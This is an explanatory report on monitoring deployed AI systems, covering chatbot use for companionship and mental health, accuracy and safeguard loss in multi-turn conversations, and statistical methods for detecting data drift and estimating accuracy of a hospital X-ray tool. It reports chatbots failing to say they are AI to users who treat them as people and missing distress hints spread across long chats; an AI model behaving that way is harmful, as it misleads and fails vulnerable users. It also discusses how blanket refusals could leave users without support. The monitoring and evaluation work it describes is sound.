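A general-purpose chatbot has no short list of approved tasks, and a user can move from homework to a family crisis within one conversation. Surveys from 2026 suggest that personal use is now common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, in which 33% said they had an AI companion and 68% had asked AI for advice. A lack of friends doesn't explain most of this use, since about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

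The Express Tribune's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports on a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, and 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with one, compared with 37% for psychologists and 68% for friends. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

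These surveys ask different questions and each covers a single period, so they cannot show how fast such use is growing. They do show that many users will want something else from a chatbot tested mainly on coding and factual questions. Those users often don't choose a product made for that. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a British survey in which two-thirds of the people who used chatbots for their mental health had used a general-purpose assistant instead of a dedicated app.

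When people use a chatbot for companionship, it can fail in ways that a test of factual accuracy would miss, such as by letting a lonely user believe it is a person. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) sets out a code of conduct for such conversations and tests 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the second-lowest rate of violations, yet it broke at least one rule on 41% of the messages. In 59% of the cases where the user seemed to treat it as a real person, it failed to make clear that it was an AI. The researchers selected messages on which older models had failed, so these rates are much higher than one would expect in ordinary chats.

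### Safeguards and accuracy in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI did not report how often this happened.

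The first controlled experiments on multi-turn conversations used tasks that have right answers. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user first asks only how long until Jay is ready, then reveals one fact per message. If the model answers before the user mentions the melting, it will give three hours instead of the correct five.

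"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports tests of 15 models on six kinds of task, with each instruction split into pieces and revealed over several messages. Each instruction was run ten times per model, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. Scores were on average 39% lower than when models received the complete instruction at once. When models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so rewording explains little of the drop. The test was lenient, since a conversation ended successfully as soon as any attempt was correct.

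The models lost some ability, but mostly they became less consistent. Averaged over instructions, the score from the better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to guess at missing facts, offer a full solution too early and then stick to it. Conversations of only two messages were enough to cause the problem in the two models that the researchers tested for this. Repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, still well below the 93% it achieved with the complete instruction.

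Newer models have improved unevenly. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on later models, accuracy fell by an average of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the original tasks and tested eight models, some of them small. Average accuracy was 92% with one message and 55% with several. The table compares one of their stronger models with one of the best from the 2025 study.

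| Percentage correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one message | Gemini 2.5 Pro, several | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Laban and Hayashi | Laban and Hayashi | Chen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
| Programming | 97 | 68 | 97 | 88 |
| Database queries | 97 | 44 | 94 | 42 |
| Calls to software tools | 98 | 36 | 95 | 51 |
| School mathematics | 90 | 64 | 95 | 65 |

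The comparison is rough because the 2026 test scored only the final answer, but it suggests that good results in multi-turn programming do not carry over to other tasks.

Chen and colleagues also had the simulated user propose a change and then reject it. For example, a user buying four bags considers buying two, then decides to stay with four. Average accuracy fell further, to 47%, and about 60% of the new errors contained the rejected proposal. In a separate test on four models, accuracy fell by 8 points when the researchers added four rounds of clarification that left the task unchanged.

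Scores also fall in more natural conversations, but these results are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the opening question to 59 on the follow-ups, but the follow-ups may have been harder. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports a smaller fall for Claude Opus 4.8, from 74.7% to 68.6%, and warns that its scoring method may cause part of such falls.

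Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the ability but misread what the user wants. A result from Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, fits that view. They trained small models to answer a request spread over several messages as they would answer the complete one, and the models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Whichever explanation is right, a hospital buying a chatbot will overestimate how well it serves people who explain themselves bit by bit if it tests the chatbot only with complete questions.

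People often reveal distress bit by bit. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental-health support workers in London to write nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a scripted user asks for everyday help over 21 messages and gives five hints, such as sleeping badly or avoiding friends. In one version all five hints come in the last message, and in the other one hint comes every fifth message. The support workers decided how strong a response each scenario called for and almost never lowered that standard when the hints were scattered.

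GPT-5.5 met the standard in 59% of conversations when the hints came together and in 3% when they were scattered. Grok 4.3 dropped from 41% to 3%, DeepSeek V4 from 39% to 6% and Llama 4 Maverick from 26% to 4%. Anthropic's models did much better, with Claude Opus 5 going from 97% to 87% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%. Even with scattered hints, GPT-5.5 suggested some form of support in 71% of conversations, but usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. The study scored only the last reply, so a model that had recommended a doctor at message 16 and did not repeat the advice could count as failing.

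Both versions had 21 messages, so the experiment measures the effect of scattering the hints, not the effect of length. On length, Peart and colleagues cite Kalinich and colleagues, who inserted statements about suicide after up to 200 turns of real therapy transcripts. Models flagged the statements less reliably the later they appeared. This evidence from outside OpenAI supports the company's statement. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which tested nine chatbots on simulated vulnerable users, also found that risk typically built up over several turns.

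OpenAI has since reported progress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the company's figure of over 95% reliability in longer conversations. More recently, OpenAI reported that giving ChatGPT summaries of safety-relevant context improved its responses further. These claims are compatible with the 3% for GPT-5.5, because the standards differ and Peart's team used the developer interface, without ChatGPT's additional safeguards. The results don't show how well ChatGPT itself responds to scattered hints.

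### How to measure use

The simplest measurement is an eligibility check, which compares each input with the statement of intended use. For the X-ray tool, software can read the patient's age, the view and the make of scanner from the data stored with the image. It then passes the scan to the model, holds it back, or passes it with a warning. The hospital should count all three outcomes every month, and missing values separately. It should also look for values that are suspiciously common, since 40 patients born on 1 January 1980 would reveal the workaround in the emergency department. A chatbot's operator has much less to check, often only an age that the user typed in.

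The override rate is the share of outputs that users reject. The baseline gives a rough idea of what it should be. Of the tool's 1,400 monthly flags, 950 are wrong, so radiologists who check carefully should reject about 68%. If they reject only 50% while the tool and the patients are unchanged, they are accepting at least 250 false flags a month. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of disagreement between AI and humans rising from 3% to 8% over two audits, which should prompt a review. A fall in the override rate should also prompt one, because it may mean staff have stopped checking.

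The abandonment rate is the share of sessions that users leave before finishing, or of results they never open. It is ambiguous on its own, because someone who leaves a chatbot after one answer may have found what they needed or given up.

Neither rate shows what people use a chatbot for. Reading their conversations would, but it would invade their privacy, and there are far too many to read. In 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio that uses language models to summarise and group conversations, so that analysts can study patterns of use without reading individual chats. It works roughly as follows:

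1. Clio takes a sample of conversations.
2. A language model summarises what each user wanted, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. Clio also records features such as the language and the number of messages.
3. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
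4. A language model writes a title and a description for each group.
5. Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private details.
6. The groups go into a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones, and analysts browse the groups and their sizes.

A hospital with a chatbot for booking appointments could sort each month's conversations into the same groups and discover that questions about medicine doses had grown from 2% of conversations in month 1 to 9% in month 6. The groups need to stay the same because creating new ones each month can change the shares even when use is stable.

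The privacy safeguards also hide some uses. If the minimum group size is 100 users, a group of 60 children asking about self-harm will not appear. Summaries also lose detail. In Peart's experiment, an accurate summary of a conversation with scattered hints might mention only cooking and a message to a friend. Developers therefore also need to examine some whole conversations, under strict controls. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes such an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and proposes the method as a complement to testing before launch.

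### What usage data leave out, and the case for unplanned use

A log contains what people typed, which is weak evidence of their intent. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller could come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger. The user's identity is also uncertain, because children can give a false age and families share accounts.

The log also stops when the user closes the chat. Peart and colleagues cite a four-week study of 981 people in which those who used an assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. The researchers had to ask the participants to find this. The link does not show that the assistant made people lonely, since lonely people may use it more.

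Unplanned use can also do good. In the British survey of people who had used chatbots for their mental health, 66% found them beneficial and 20% said that chatbots had helped them avoid a possible crisis. However, 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9% said that a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These are people's own accounts, with no comparison group, so we can't tell from them whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The reported benefits are still a reason not to simply block such conversations. About a quarter of these users had turned to a chatbot because of long waits for support, and a refusal might leave them without any support.

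Blocking does less harm with the X-ray tool, because a radiologist will read a child's scan anyway. The hospital can keep children's scans out of the tool's queue, run a silent trial on them, and ask the vendor to seek wider approval if the results are good. A chatbot company usually has no such safe alternative. If many of its users treat the product as a counsellor, the company has to test it as one, even if it was built for something else.

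## Spotting changes in inputs and outputs without knowing the right answers

An eligibility check catches only the departures that somebody anticipated. A more general approach is to compare all of this month's scans and scores with those from the baseline period to test whether they still look alike. The hospital may wait months for confirmed diagnoses, but it has the scans and the tool's scores on the same day.

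### The common procedure

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Choose a reference window, a period that stands for normal behaviour, such as the X-ray tool's first three months.
2. Choose a current window, such as the past two weeks.
3. Choose a representation, meaning what to compare. It could be patients' ages, scanner types, the tool's scores, or a list of numbers that summarises each image.
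4. Choose a distance, a formula that turns the difference between the two windows into one number.
5. Choose a threshold, and raise an alarm when the distance exceeds it.

If the hospital always uses the previous month as its reference window, it can miss a slow change for years, because neighbouring months differ little. A fixed reference window from the summer may cause an alarm every winter. With a short current window, the hospital can detect a change sooner, but the window contains few cases, so only large changes stand out from chance.

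The threshold can be a rule of thumb or be based on a p-value, which is the probability of a distance at least this large if nothing had changed. Teams often raise an alarm when p is below 5%, which produces a false alarm in about one of every 20 comparisons between periods that do not differ.

### The population stability index

Banks use this procedure to monitor scorecards, models that estimate from a customer's details how likely the customer is to default on a loan. A bank may have to wait a year to find out whether its estimates were right. In the meantime, it checks whether its customers still resemble those on whom it built the scorecard. According to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, the most widely used measure is the population stability index:

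PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of cases in group j in the reference window, pⱼ is the share now, and the sum runs over all groups. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change.

Suppose the X-ray tool receives scans from three types of scanner, and the hospital starts using its portable machines more often:

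| Scanner | Share at baseline | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 2% | 7% | 0.063 |
| Fixed, make A | 48% | 46% | 0.001 |
| Fixed, make B | 50% | 47% | 0.002 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | about 0.065 |

Portable scans have more than tripled, from 200 a month to 700, yet the index is below the warning line. This is because the formula multiplies the logarithm of the relative change, which is large here, by the change in share, which is only five percentage points.

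Whether this matters depends on how well the tool reads portable scans. Suppose 15% of them show disease. If the tool misses 10% of the scans that show disease, as it does overall, the misses among portable scans rise from 3 a month to about 10. If it misses 40%, they rise from 12 to 42, but the index is 0.065 in both cases.

The customary thresholds also have no fixed error rate, as Yurdakul (2018) pointed out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*. With ten groups of equal size and 200 cases in each window, chance alone pushes the index above 0.1 in about 35% of comparisons. With 10,000 cases in each window, an index of just 0.004 would be statistically significant. The index becomes infinite if a group is empty in one window, which can happen by chance. If 2% of scans are portable, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none.

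Other measures can give conflicting results. One that du Pisanie and colleagues propose averages the standardised change in each group. It gives 0.056 for the scanners, also below its suggested threshold of 0.1. Their other measure, the overlap between the two distributions, is 95%, which suggests little change. An older measure takes the largest relative change in any group. It gives 2.5, an increase of 250%, for the portable machines. However, it is too sensitive to small changes in tiny groups, since a scanner that takes two scans one month and five the next would give 1.5. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure based on the chi-squared statistic, with thresholds that depend on the sample size and the number of groups. Whichever measure the hospital picks, it should also look at the share of each group, which takes little effort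 with three scanner types.

### Comparing scores and images

The tool's scores have an order, so the hospital can compare them without sorting them into groups. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the share of cases at or below each value z, written F(z), and finds the largest gap between the two windows:

D = max over z of |F₁(z) − F₂(z)|

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores in two windows. If 86% of scans scored at or below the tool's threshold at baseline and 82% do now, D is at least 0.04. With 10,000 scans in each window, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 0.02, but with 200 in each it must exceed about 0.14.

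Scanner types have no natural order, so engineers would use a chi-squared test, which compares the count in each group with the count expected if both windows had the same mix. For the table above, with 10,000 scans in each window, the statistic is about 291. If the mix had not changed, only 5% of comparisons would give a value above 6. The change is therefore almost certainly not due to chance, even though the stability index stayed below its warning line.

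A hospital that runs many such tests is likely to get false alarms. If it tests 30 independent features at the 5% level, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so with 30 tests an alarm requires a p-value below 0.17%. Testing features separately can also miss a change in how they combine. For example, the hospital might take the same number of portable scans and see the same number of elderly patients as before, but now use the portable machines mainly for the elderly.

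Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead. It needs a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the lists of numbers that represent the cases, and σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Identical cases score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. The discrepancy is then

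MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 · average k(old, new)

with each average taken over pairs of different cases. If scans from the same window have an average similarity of 0.60, and an old and a new scan have an average similarity of 0.55, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.10 = 0.10. If the two windows came from the same distribution, it would be close to zero.

To get a p-value, software pools all the cases, reassigns them at random to "old" and "new", and recalculates the discrepancy, perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a discrepancy at least as large as the one between the actual windows. The amount of computation rises with the square of the number of cases. Two windows of 10,000 scans contain about 200 million pairs, so teams usually work with samples.

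Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. Engineers split each window in half, train the classifier on one half of each, and test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it should be right about 50% of the time. Suppose the test set has 1,000 scans, half old and half new, and the classifier gets 540 right. Guessing would get at least that many right less than 1% of the time, so the windows probably differ. Engineers can then look at the scans that the classifier most confidently labels as new. They may find that the difference is trivial, such as a new date format in the corner of the image.

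### An early comparison of detectors

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many combinations of representation and test on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals). They altered the data, for instance by adding noise to the images, rotating them or removing many examples of one class, and measured how often each detector raised an alarm at the 5% significance level.

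The best representation overall was the output of an ordinary classifier that already sorted the images into ten classes. The researchers ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of its ten probabilities and applied the Bonferroni correction. The table compares this method with the same test on raw pixels and with the classifier that separates old data from new.

| Shifts detected, by number of new images | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
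|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the existing classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

This meant that anyone already running a model could monitor its outputs without building anything else. But small shifts were hard to detect. When the researchers removed examples of one class, which resembles a prevalence shift, the best detector raised an alarm in 7% of tests with 100 images and 40% with 1,000. When only a tenth of the images were altered, it took about 1,000 images to detect the change half the time.

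These percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because the images were tiny and most of the shifts were artificial. An X-ray tool that outputs a single score also provides less to compare than a model that outputs ten probabilities. But later hospital studies adopted the method.

### Chest X-rays before and during the pandemic

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital group in Ontario. Their model detected 14 findings. They used MMD to compare windows of X-rays, based on a 512-number summary of each image, the model's 14 outputs, or both. They also tracked the model's performance.

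Kore and colleagues used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test, comparing 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods. The combined detector raised an alarm for the first wave, though with a delay, while the average AUROC hardly moved. The researchers conclude that performance is a poor proxy for changes in the data. They are right, but the result doesn't show that the detector found a danger that performance tracking had missed. The model may still have recognised its 14 findings as well as before. COVID-19 was not one of them, so the AUROC could not show whether the model was failing patients who had it.

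The researchers then created artificial shifts by replacing part of a 4,000-image sample with images from one patient group. Replacing 5% with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65 and for inpatients. This is partly because the groups started at different sizes. The youngest group made up 6% of patients, so the 5% replacement nearly doubled its share to 11%, while the 30% replacement raised the share of over-65s only from 62% to 73%. Group size doesn't fully explain the results, because the detector was better at spotting extra inpatients (57% of the total) than extra outpatients (19%), and the researchers could not say why.

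The detector was much more sensitive with a larger sample. With 4,000 images, it raised an alarm after the researchers replaced 40% of the sample with men, which would move a balanced sample from 50% to 70% men. With 500 images, its results were never close to statistically significant. The X-ray tool collects 4,000 scans in 12 days, but a clinic that takes 20 scans a day would need more than six months.

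Performance measures averaged over all 14 findings typically changed by less than 3%. Measures for single findings were more sensitive but noisy. Kore and colleagues still consider performance monitoring essential. They say that if reliable labels arrive quickly and performance has dropped, input monitoring can help explain the drop but does not make patients safer. It is more useful when labels are late or expensive, because the hospital can use an alarm to decide when to pay for more labelling. It can also reveal that a labelled sample no longer resembles the patients. For example, if the hospital still draws 2% of its sample from portable machines when they take 7% of the scans, its accuracy figure reflects last year's mix of patients.

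### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used patient records instead of images in the largest of these studies, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*. They analysed 143,049 patients on general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model estimated every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, using 91 features such as laboratory results. After trying several detectors on artificial shifts, they chose to apply MMD to the model's outputs. To simulate live monitoring, they moved a 14-day window forward one day at a time.

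They tested shifts that a hospital might plausibly meet:

- **Patients:** The detector found no difference between the sexes. The difference between age groups grew as patients got younger, and patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals also differed from the rest.
- **Hospitals:** A model trained at community hospitals met a shift at academic hospitals, but a model trained at academic hospitals met none at community hospitals.
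- **Laboratory tests:** At one hospital, changes in how many D-dimer tests (for blood clots) and BNP tests (for heart failure) doctors ordered caused alarms. AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Two other hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which measures heart damage, and the detector found no shift.
- **The pandemic:** The detector found no shift for the period as a whole, only in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown.

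There may have been no alarm for troponin because the test has little effect on the model's predictions, and a detector that uses only outputs will not react to a change in such a test. For most purposes that is an advantage, because the change is unlikely to do much harm.

Subasri and colleagues also retrained the model whenever the detector raised an alarm, and they report that this worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings used the previous 60 days of data, a p-value threshold of 1%, and 1,000 hospital stays per test. They report an AUROC gain of 0.44 (standard deviation 0.02) over a model left unchanged during the pandemic.

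This figure is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56. The original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups the paper describes. If retraining had brought performance up to 0.87, the unchanged model would have been at 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The study supports the claim that retraining after alarms helped, but this figure can't be used to estimate how much.

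### Why an alarm and a decline can come apart

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers in each sample, the p-value is 0.15%, so the test would alert the bank to a change few people would care about. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces such alerts, but the size of a change in the inputs is also a poor guide to harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. The detectors found an obvious shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer.

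In *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts for the responsible deployment*, an earlier version of the Toronto study, Subasri and colleagues called any statistically significant shift "harmful". One such shift, in patients aged 45 to 64, came with no fall in AUROC.

Tests on commercial products have the same difficulty. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two chest X-ray tools on stored scans from British hospitals, using a monitoring platform. Some of the team work for the platform's maker. At one site, the platform flagged 78 of 898 scans as unusual, and most of these had real problems such as poor positioning. Flagging such scans is useful for quality control, but the total reveals little about how common the problems are, because the researchers based the threshold on the 90th percentile of the same scans.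 That method would flag nearly a tenth of any collection. Charts of the tools' outputs also signalled drift for four findings, although neither vendor had updated its model. Without diagnoses, nobody could tell whether the patients had changed, the tools had become less accurate, or the signals were due to chance. Evidence from live use is even scarcer. Naveed and colleagues found that, of 78 sources presenting a monitoring method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production.

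The opposite failure, a decline with no alarm, is more dangerous. In pure concept drift, Pₜ(x) stays the same, and so does the distribution of outputs, because f(x) depends only on x. A test of either at the 5% level will then raise an alarm 5% of the time, the same rate as with no drift, however much data is collected. Suppose doctors widen the definition of disease to include faint shadows, so that 100 more scans a month count as diseased, and the tool flags only 20 of them. Its sensitivity drops from 90% to 78%, while the images, the scores and the number of flags stay the same. Lenders face a similar problem when interest rates rise, because applicants may look the same on paper but be less able to repay.

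A decline can also be too small to see in the outputs. If false flags stayed the same, the gateway update in month 10 lowered the monthly total only from 1,400 flags to 1,360, and two ordinary months can differ by more than 90 flags by chance. A monitor on the images might have detected the new processing, but one on the flag count would probably have missed it. Changes can also cancel each other out, so the average score may not move at all if sicker patients push it up while a fault pushes it down.

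To find out whether a detected shift is harmful, the hospital needs some labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with the cases that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, this meant labelling between one in 100 and one in 1,000 cases. For the X-ray tool, a radiologist could read 100 such scans in detail. If the tool does well on them, the shift is probably harmless. If it does badly, the hospital knows which kinds of scan to investigate, but not how far overall accuracy has fallen, because these scans are the most unusual ones. This approach can't detect pure concept drift, where no scans look new. For that, the hospital also needs labels for ordinary cases, such as those in an audit sample.

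## Estimating accuracy when the right answers come late or never

Label delay is the time between a model's output and the arrival of the right answer, or label. Suppose a bank counts a loan as bad if the borrower defaults within 12 months. After three months, some loans have already gone bad, but the bank can't call any loan good until the year is over, so every label it has is a default. If its model starts to fail in January, the bank won't have a full set of outcomes for January's borrowers until the following January, after another year of lending with the same model.

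Cancer screening has a similar problem. A woman with a suspicious mammogram may have a biopsy result within weeks. If the mammogram looks clear, nobody does a biopsy, and a missed cancer may be discovered only when she finds a lump or goes to her next screening, normally three years later in Britain. False alarms are therefore identified long before missed cancers. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that labels often arrive after the damage is done, or not at all.

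Some labels never arrive because the system's output decides which cases get one. This is selective labelling. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose the hospital checks only the X-rays that its tool flags. It learns that 450 of the 1,400 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 32%, but not how many of the 8,600 unflagged scans show disease. If 50 do, the tool's sensitivity is 90%. If 150 do, it is 75%, and if 450 do, it is 50%. The positive predictive value is 32% in all three cases. (Treatment can also alter the outcome itself, which is a separate problem.)

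### The pneumothorax audit

The Royal College of Radiologists describes an example audit of a tool that looks for pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung that can make it collapse. In the simple version, staff collect the X-rays the tool flagged and check each image and report. This measures the positive predictive value, and staff can also see whether emergency doctors had recognised the condition before the report arrived. It can't measure sensitivity, because staff don't check the unflagged X-rays.

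In the in-depth version, software searches all the radiologists' reports for mentions of pneumothorax, ignoring phrases such as "no pneumothorax". Staff compare the results with the tool's output, and ideally an expert radiologist settles any disagreements. The hospital can now count cases that the radiologist reported and the tool missed. But if both missed a pneumothorax, their results match, and the audit counts the scan as a true negative.

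This can make a tool look better when its users get worse. In the earlier example, the X-ray tool left 50 diseased scans unflagged each year, of which radiologists spotted 45 in the first year and 35 in the second. An audit based on their reports would put the tool's sensitivity at 450 out of 495 (91%) in the first year and 450 out of 485 (93%) in the second, although the tool had not changed. The guidance suggests that full expert review may be unnecessary for detecting drift if the hospital applies the same method consistently, but this is true only if the radiologists' miss rate also stays the same.

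The audit can start during a silent trial, which the guidance calls shadow mode. The hospital can then work out how many extra cases the tool would have found. If experts confirm 100 cases of pneumothorax, and the tool flagged four that the original reports missed, the "enhanced detection rate" is 4%.

### Average confidence

Several methods estimate accuracy without any new labels. The simplest relies on calibration:

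1. Calibrate the scores on labelled cases from the baseline period.
2. Add up the scores of this month's flagged scans. The total is the expected number of correct flags.
3. Add up the scores of the unflagged scans. The total is the expected number of missed cases.
4. Calculate sensitivity, or any other measure, from these totals.

If the X-ray tool's 1,400 flagged scans have an average score of 0.32, about 450 of them should show disease. If the 8,600 unflagged scans average 0.0058, about 50 of them should too. The tool would then have flagged about 450 of 500 diseased scans, an estimated sensitivity of 90%.

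Kivimäki (2025) shows how to calculate a confidence interval for such estimates. Here the interval would run from roughly 36 to 64 missed cases, but it accounts only for chance variation and assumes that the scores are right. If 1.2% rather than 0.6% of the unflagged scans show disease, the tool misses about 100 patients and its sensitivity is 82%. Overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.5%, so a method can estimate accuracy well and still get sensitivity badly wrong.

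Because a prevalence shift worsens calibration, it also makes these estimates less accurate. Suppose that correctly flagged scans have an average score of 0.50 and wrongly flagged ones 0.24. In the earlier example, where prevalence falls to 2%, the tool flags 180 diseased scans and 980 healthy ones. Their scores add up to about 320, which gives an estimated positive predictive value of 28%, while the true value is 16%.

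For covariate shift, Białek and colleagues recalibrate the scores to suit the new mix of cases. They train an old-versus-new classifier and use its output h, the probability that a case is new, to weight each labelled old case:

w = (number of old cases / number of new cases) · h / (1 − h)

If portable scans have gone from 2% to 7% of the total, each labelled portable scan gets a weight of about 3.5. The researchers then recalibrate the model on the weighted cases and add up the new scores as before. In tests on more than 900 combinations of dataset and model, all using US census data, this method gave better estimates than the others they tried. It has no guarantee under concept drift, or when the new cases include a kind missing from the labelled data, such as children, because weighting can't make up for missing cases.

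### The learned threshold

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that does not need the scores to be true probabilities. It uses the model's confidence in its answer. For the X-ray tool, that confidence is the score if the tool flags the scan and 1 minus the score if it does not.

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled cases. Say the tool is right on 900 of 1,000 scans.
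2. Find the confidence level that 900 of those 1,000 scans exceed. Say it is 0.40.
3. Count how many new scans exceed it. If 8,700 of this month's 10,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 87%.

The model will be wrong on some scans above the line and right on some below it. The method assumes only that these two groups stay equal in number after the shift.

For a rare disease, one threshold is not enough. If the tool flags every scan that scores above 0.10, its confidence that an unflagged scan is healthy is always at least 0.90. That exceeds the threshold of 0.40, so the method counts every missed patient as a correct answer. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) therefore learn separate thresholds for flagged and unflagged scans in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. At baseline, 99.4% of the unflagged scans are healthy, so engineers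 would set the unflagged threshold so that 99.4% of those scans exceed it. If only 98.8% exceed it this month, the method estimates that the tool has missed about 100 patients.

This method fails when the tool is confident in wrong answers. If a gateway fault erases faint shadows from the images, the tool may give diseased scans a score of 0.01, which is a confident negative. More scans then exceed the confidence threshold, so the estimated accuracy goes up.

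### Disagreement between models

Another way to estimate the error rate is to train two models on the same data from different random starting points, run both on the new cases, and measure how often their predictions differ. If they differ on 1,000 of 10,000 scans, the estimated error rate is 10%. This works if the two models' predictions differ about as often as the first model is wrong.

When two models answer a yes-or-no question, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of scans, and half of those errors are shared. Each is then wrong alone on 5% of scans, so they disagree on 10%, which happens to match each model's true error rate. Now suppose a new scanner obscures small shadows, so both models miss them. Each is wrong on 14% of scans, but they share errors on 10%, so they disagree on only 8%. The error rate estimated from disagreement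 has fallen, although the true rate has risen.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement more modestly, to raise an alarm only when a shift is making the model worse. Under certain assumptions, the method is statistically guaranteed to raise few false alarms and to detect harmful shifts reliably, though its detection rate varied noticeably between runs.

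### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift without assuming something about the model. Unlabelled data reveal the distribution of inputs, Pₜ(x), but accuracy also depends on the distribution of labels given those inputs, Pₜ(y | x), and many versions of Pₜ(y | x) are compatible with the same inputs.

For example, the X-ray tool might flag 2,200 scans one month instead of 1,400. The hospital has no diagnoses yet, so it can't check how many of those flags are correct.

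| | If this is covariate shift | If this is prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The share of flagged and of unflagged scans that show disease | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Diseased scans | about 750 | 1,500 |
| Missed | about 45 | 150 |
| Positive predictive value | 32% | 61% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |

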